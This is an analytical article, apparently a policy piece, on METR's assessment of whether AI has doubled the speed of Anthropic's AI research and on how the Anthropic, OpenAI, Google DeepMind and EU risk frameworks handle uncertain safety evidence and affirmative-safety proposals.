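In August, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its AI research but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements. Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim.

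METR published its findings in November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The point estimate is just below the threshold of 2, but the interval contains the threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

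The verdict also depends on what exactly the threshold measures.

- METR compared progress with the rate before October 2025, but Anthropic's threshold refers to 2018 to 2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was already a third faster than in the earlier years, the whole interval would be at or above 2.
- METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. If only that part counts, the estimate falls to about 1.7.
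- Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. If the threshold referred to productivity and these reports were even roughly right, Anthropic would have crossed it long ago.

More data would not settle which of these readings is correct. Drawing on more than the benchmark scores, METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

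Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details could help others go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy.

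### What the frameworks require

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk.

| Framework | What the developer must decide or show | What happens in doubtful cases | Confidence level |
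|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | its assessment of overall risk, in public reports | has added safeguards as a precaution | none set |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability | can treat a model as "High" without proof | none set |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | whether a model has reached a critical capability level | early-warning tests trigger a response before that level | none set |
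| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | that systemic risks are acceptable, before going ahead | developer must include a safety margin | none set |

OpenAI applied its rule in July 2025, when it released an agent with the safeguards for "High" biological capability. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but chose to be cautious. OpenAI has also set a numerical threshold for AI self-improvement, which it counts as "Critical" if, among other things, an improvement like the one between its o1 and o3 models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

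Google DeepMind's early-warning levels and the safety margin in the EU's Code both work like guard bands. The Code requires the margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor the Code gives a formula linking the width of the margin to an error rate, as measurement laboratories do, so a developer can comply with a wide margin or a narrow one.

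Attaching "95 per cent confidence" to the whole judgement would be a guess, because no one knows how often experts are wrong when they infer a real-world danger from a test score. The score itself doesn't have this problem, so a framework could require a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound for every test result and leave the rest of the argument in words. This would at least prevent a developer from clearing a model on a test that was too small.

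### Do companies' reports support their conclusions?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies, argued that evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support the companies' safety claims. The models often scored well on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the companies seldom explained why models with such scores could still be safe or what results would have changed their conclusions.

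METR (2026) made a similar criticism after a closer review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find it hard to judge such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In its wider argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could automate all of it.

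METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A report can fail to establish a true claim, just as a compliant system can fail a strict test. The absence of public reports is reasonable evidence when a model is widely used and its effects would be hard to miss, but it would be much weaker evidence before release, when the developer has to decide.

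Outside reviewers can find such gaps only if they have access to the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR could see.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

In the 2024 paper *Affirmative safety*, Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its inner workings, its training, and the developer's security and emergency plans. A developer would be presumed non-compliant until it had shown this, and could not proceed with development or release.

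Critics usually object that this amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose system will never contribute to a catastrophe, and developers can't study a system's safety before they build it. The objection came up in the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. An early version would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators later replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care", but the governor still vetoed the bill. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which is a much lighter duty.

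The objection is correct against a demand for zero risk, as it is for sites where no added radioactivity is allowed. But Wasil and colleagues ask developers to show, with several kinds of evidence, that risk is below a stated level. SB 1047 likewise did not define reasonable assurance as certainty.

Some models would still pass. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, and a weaker model would be even easier to clear. A more capable model could pass if its developer showed that its safeguards work. Safeguards are often easier to test than the absence of a capability, because the developer can measure how many attacks get through.

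The proposal would stop the development or release of models in the zone of ambiguity whose safeguards are unproven. Supporters consider this the right outcome, and a temporary one, since the halt would end when someone produced the evidence. Opponents object that it would delay useful products, and that competitors would carry on under looser rules. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Competition is a strong argument against one company binding itself, but a much weaker one against a law that binds all companies, although developers abroad might still escape it.

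How much doubt is tolerable depends on what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the harm from treating a dangerous model as safe, and *D* the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model does less expected harm when

$$p>\frac{D}{L+D}$$

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, a developer should restrict any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50 per cent. Needless extra security or monitoring does fairly little harm, so precaution is easy to defend even when the evidence is weak. A needless halt to development would do far more harm, and the case for a halt depends on how likely and how severe the catastrophe would be, which the two sides disagree about most.
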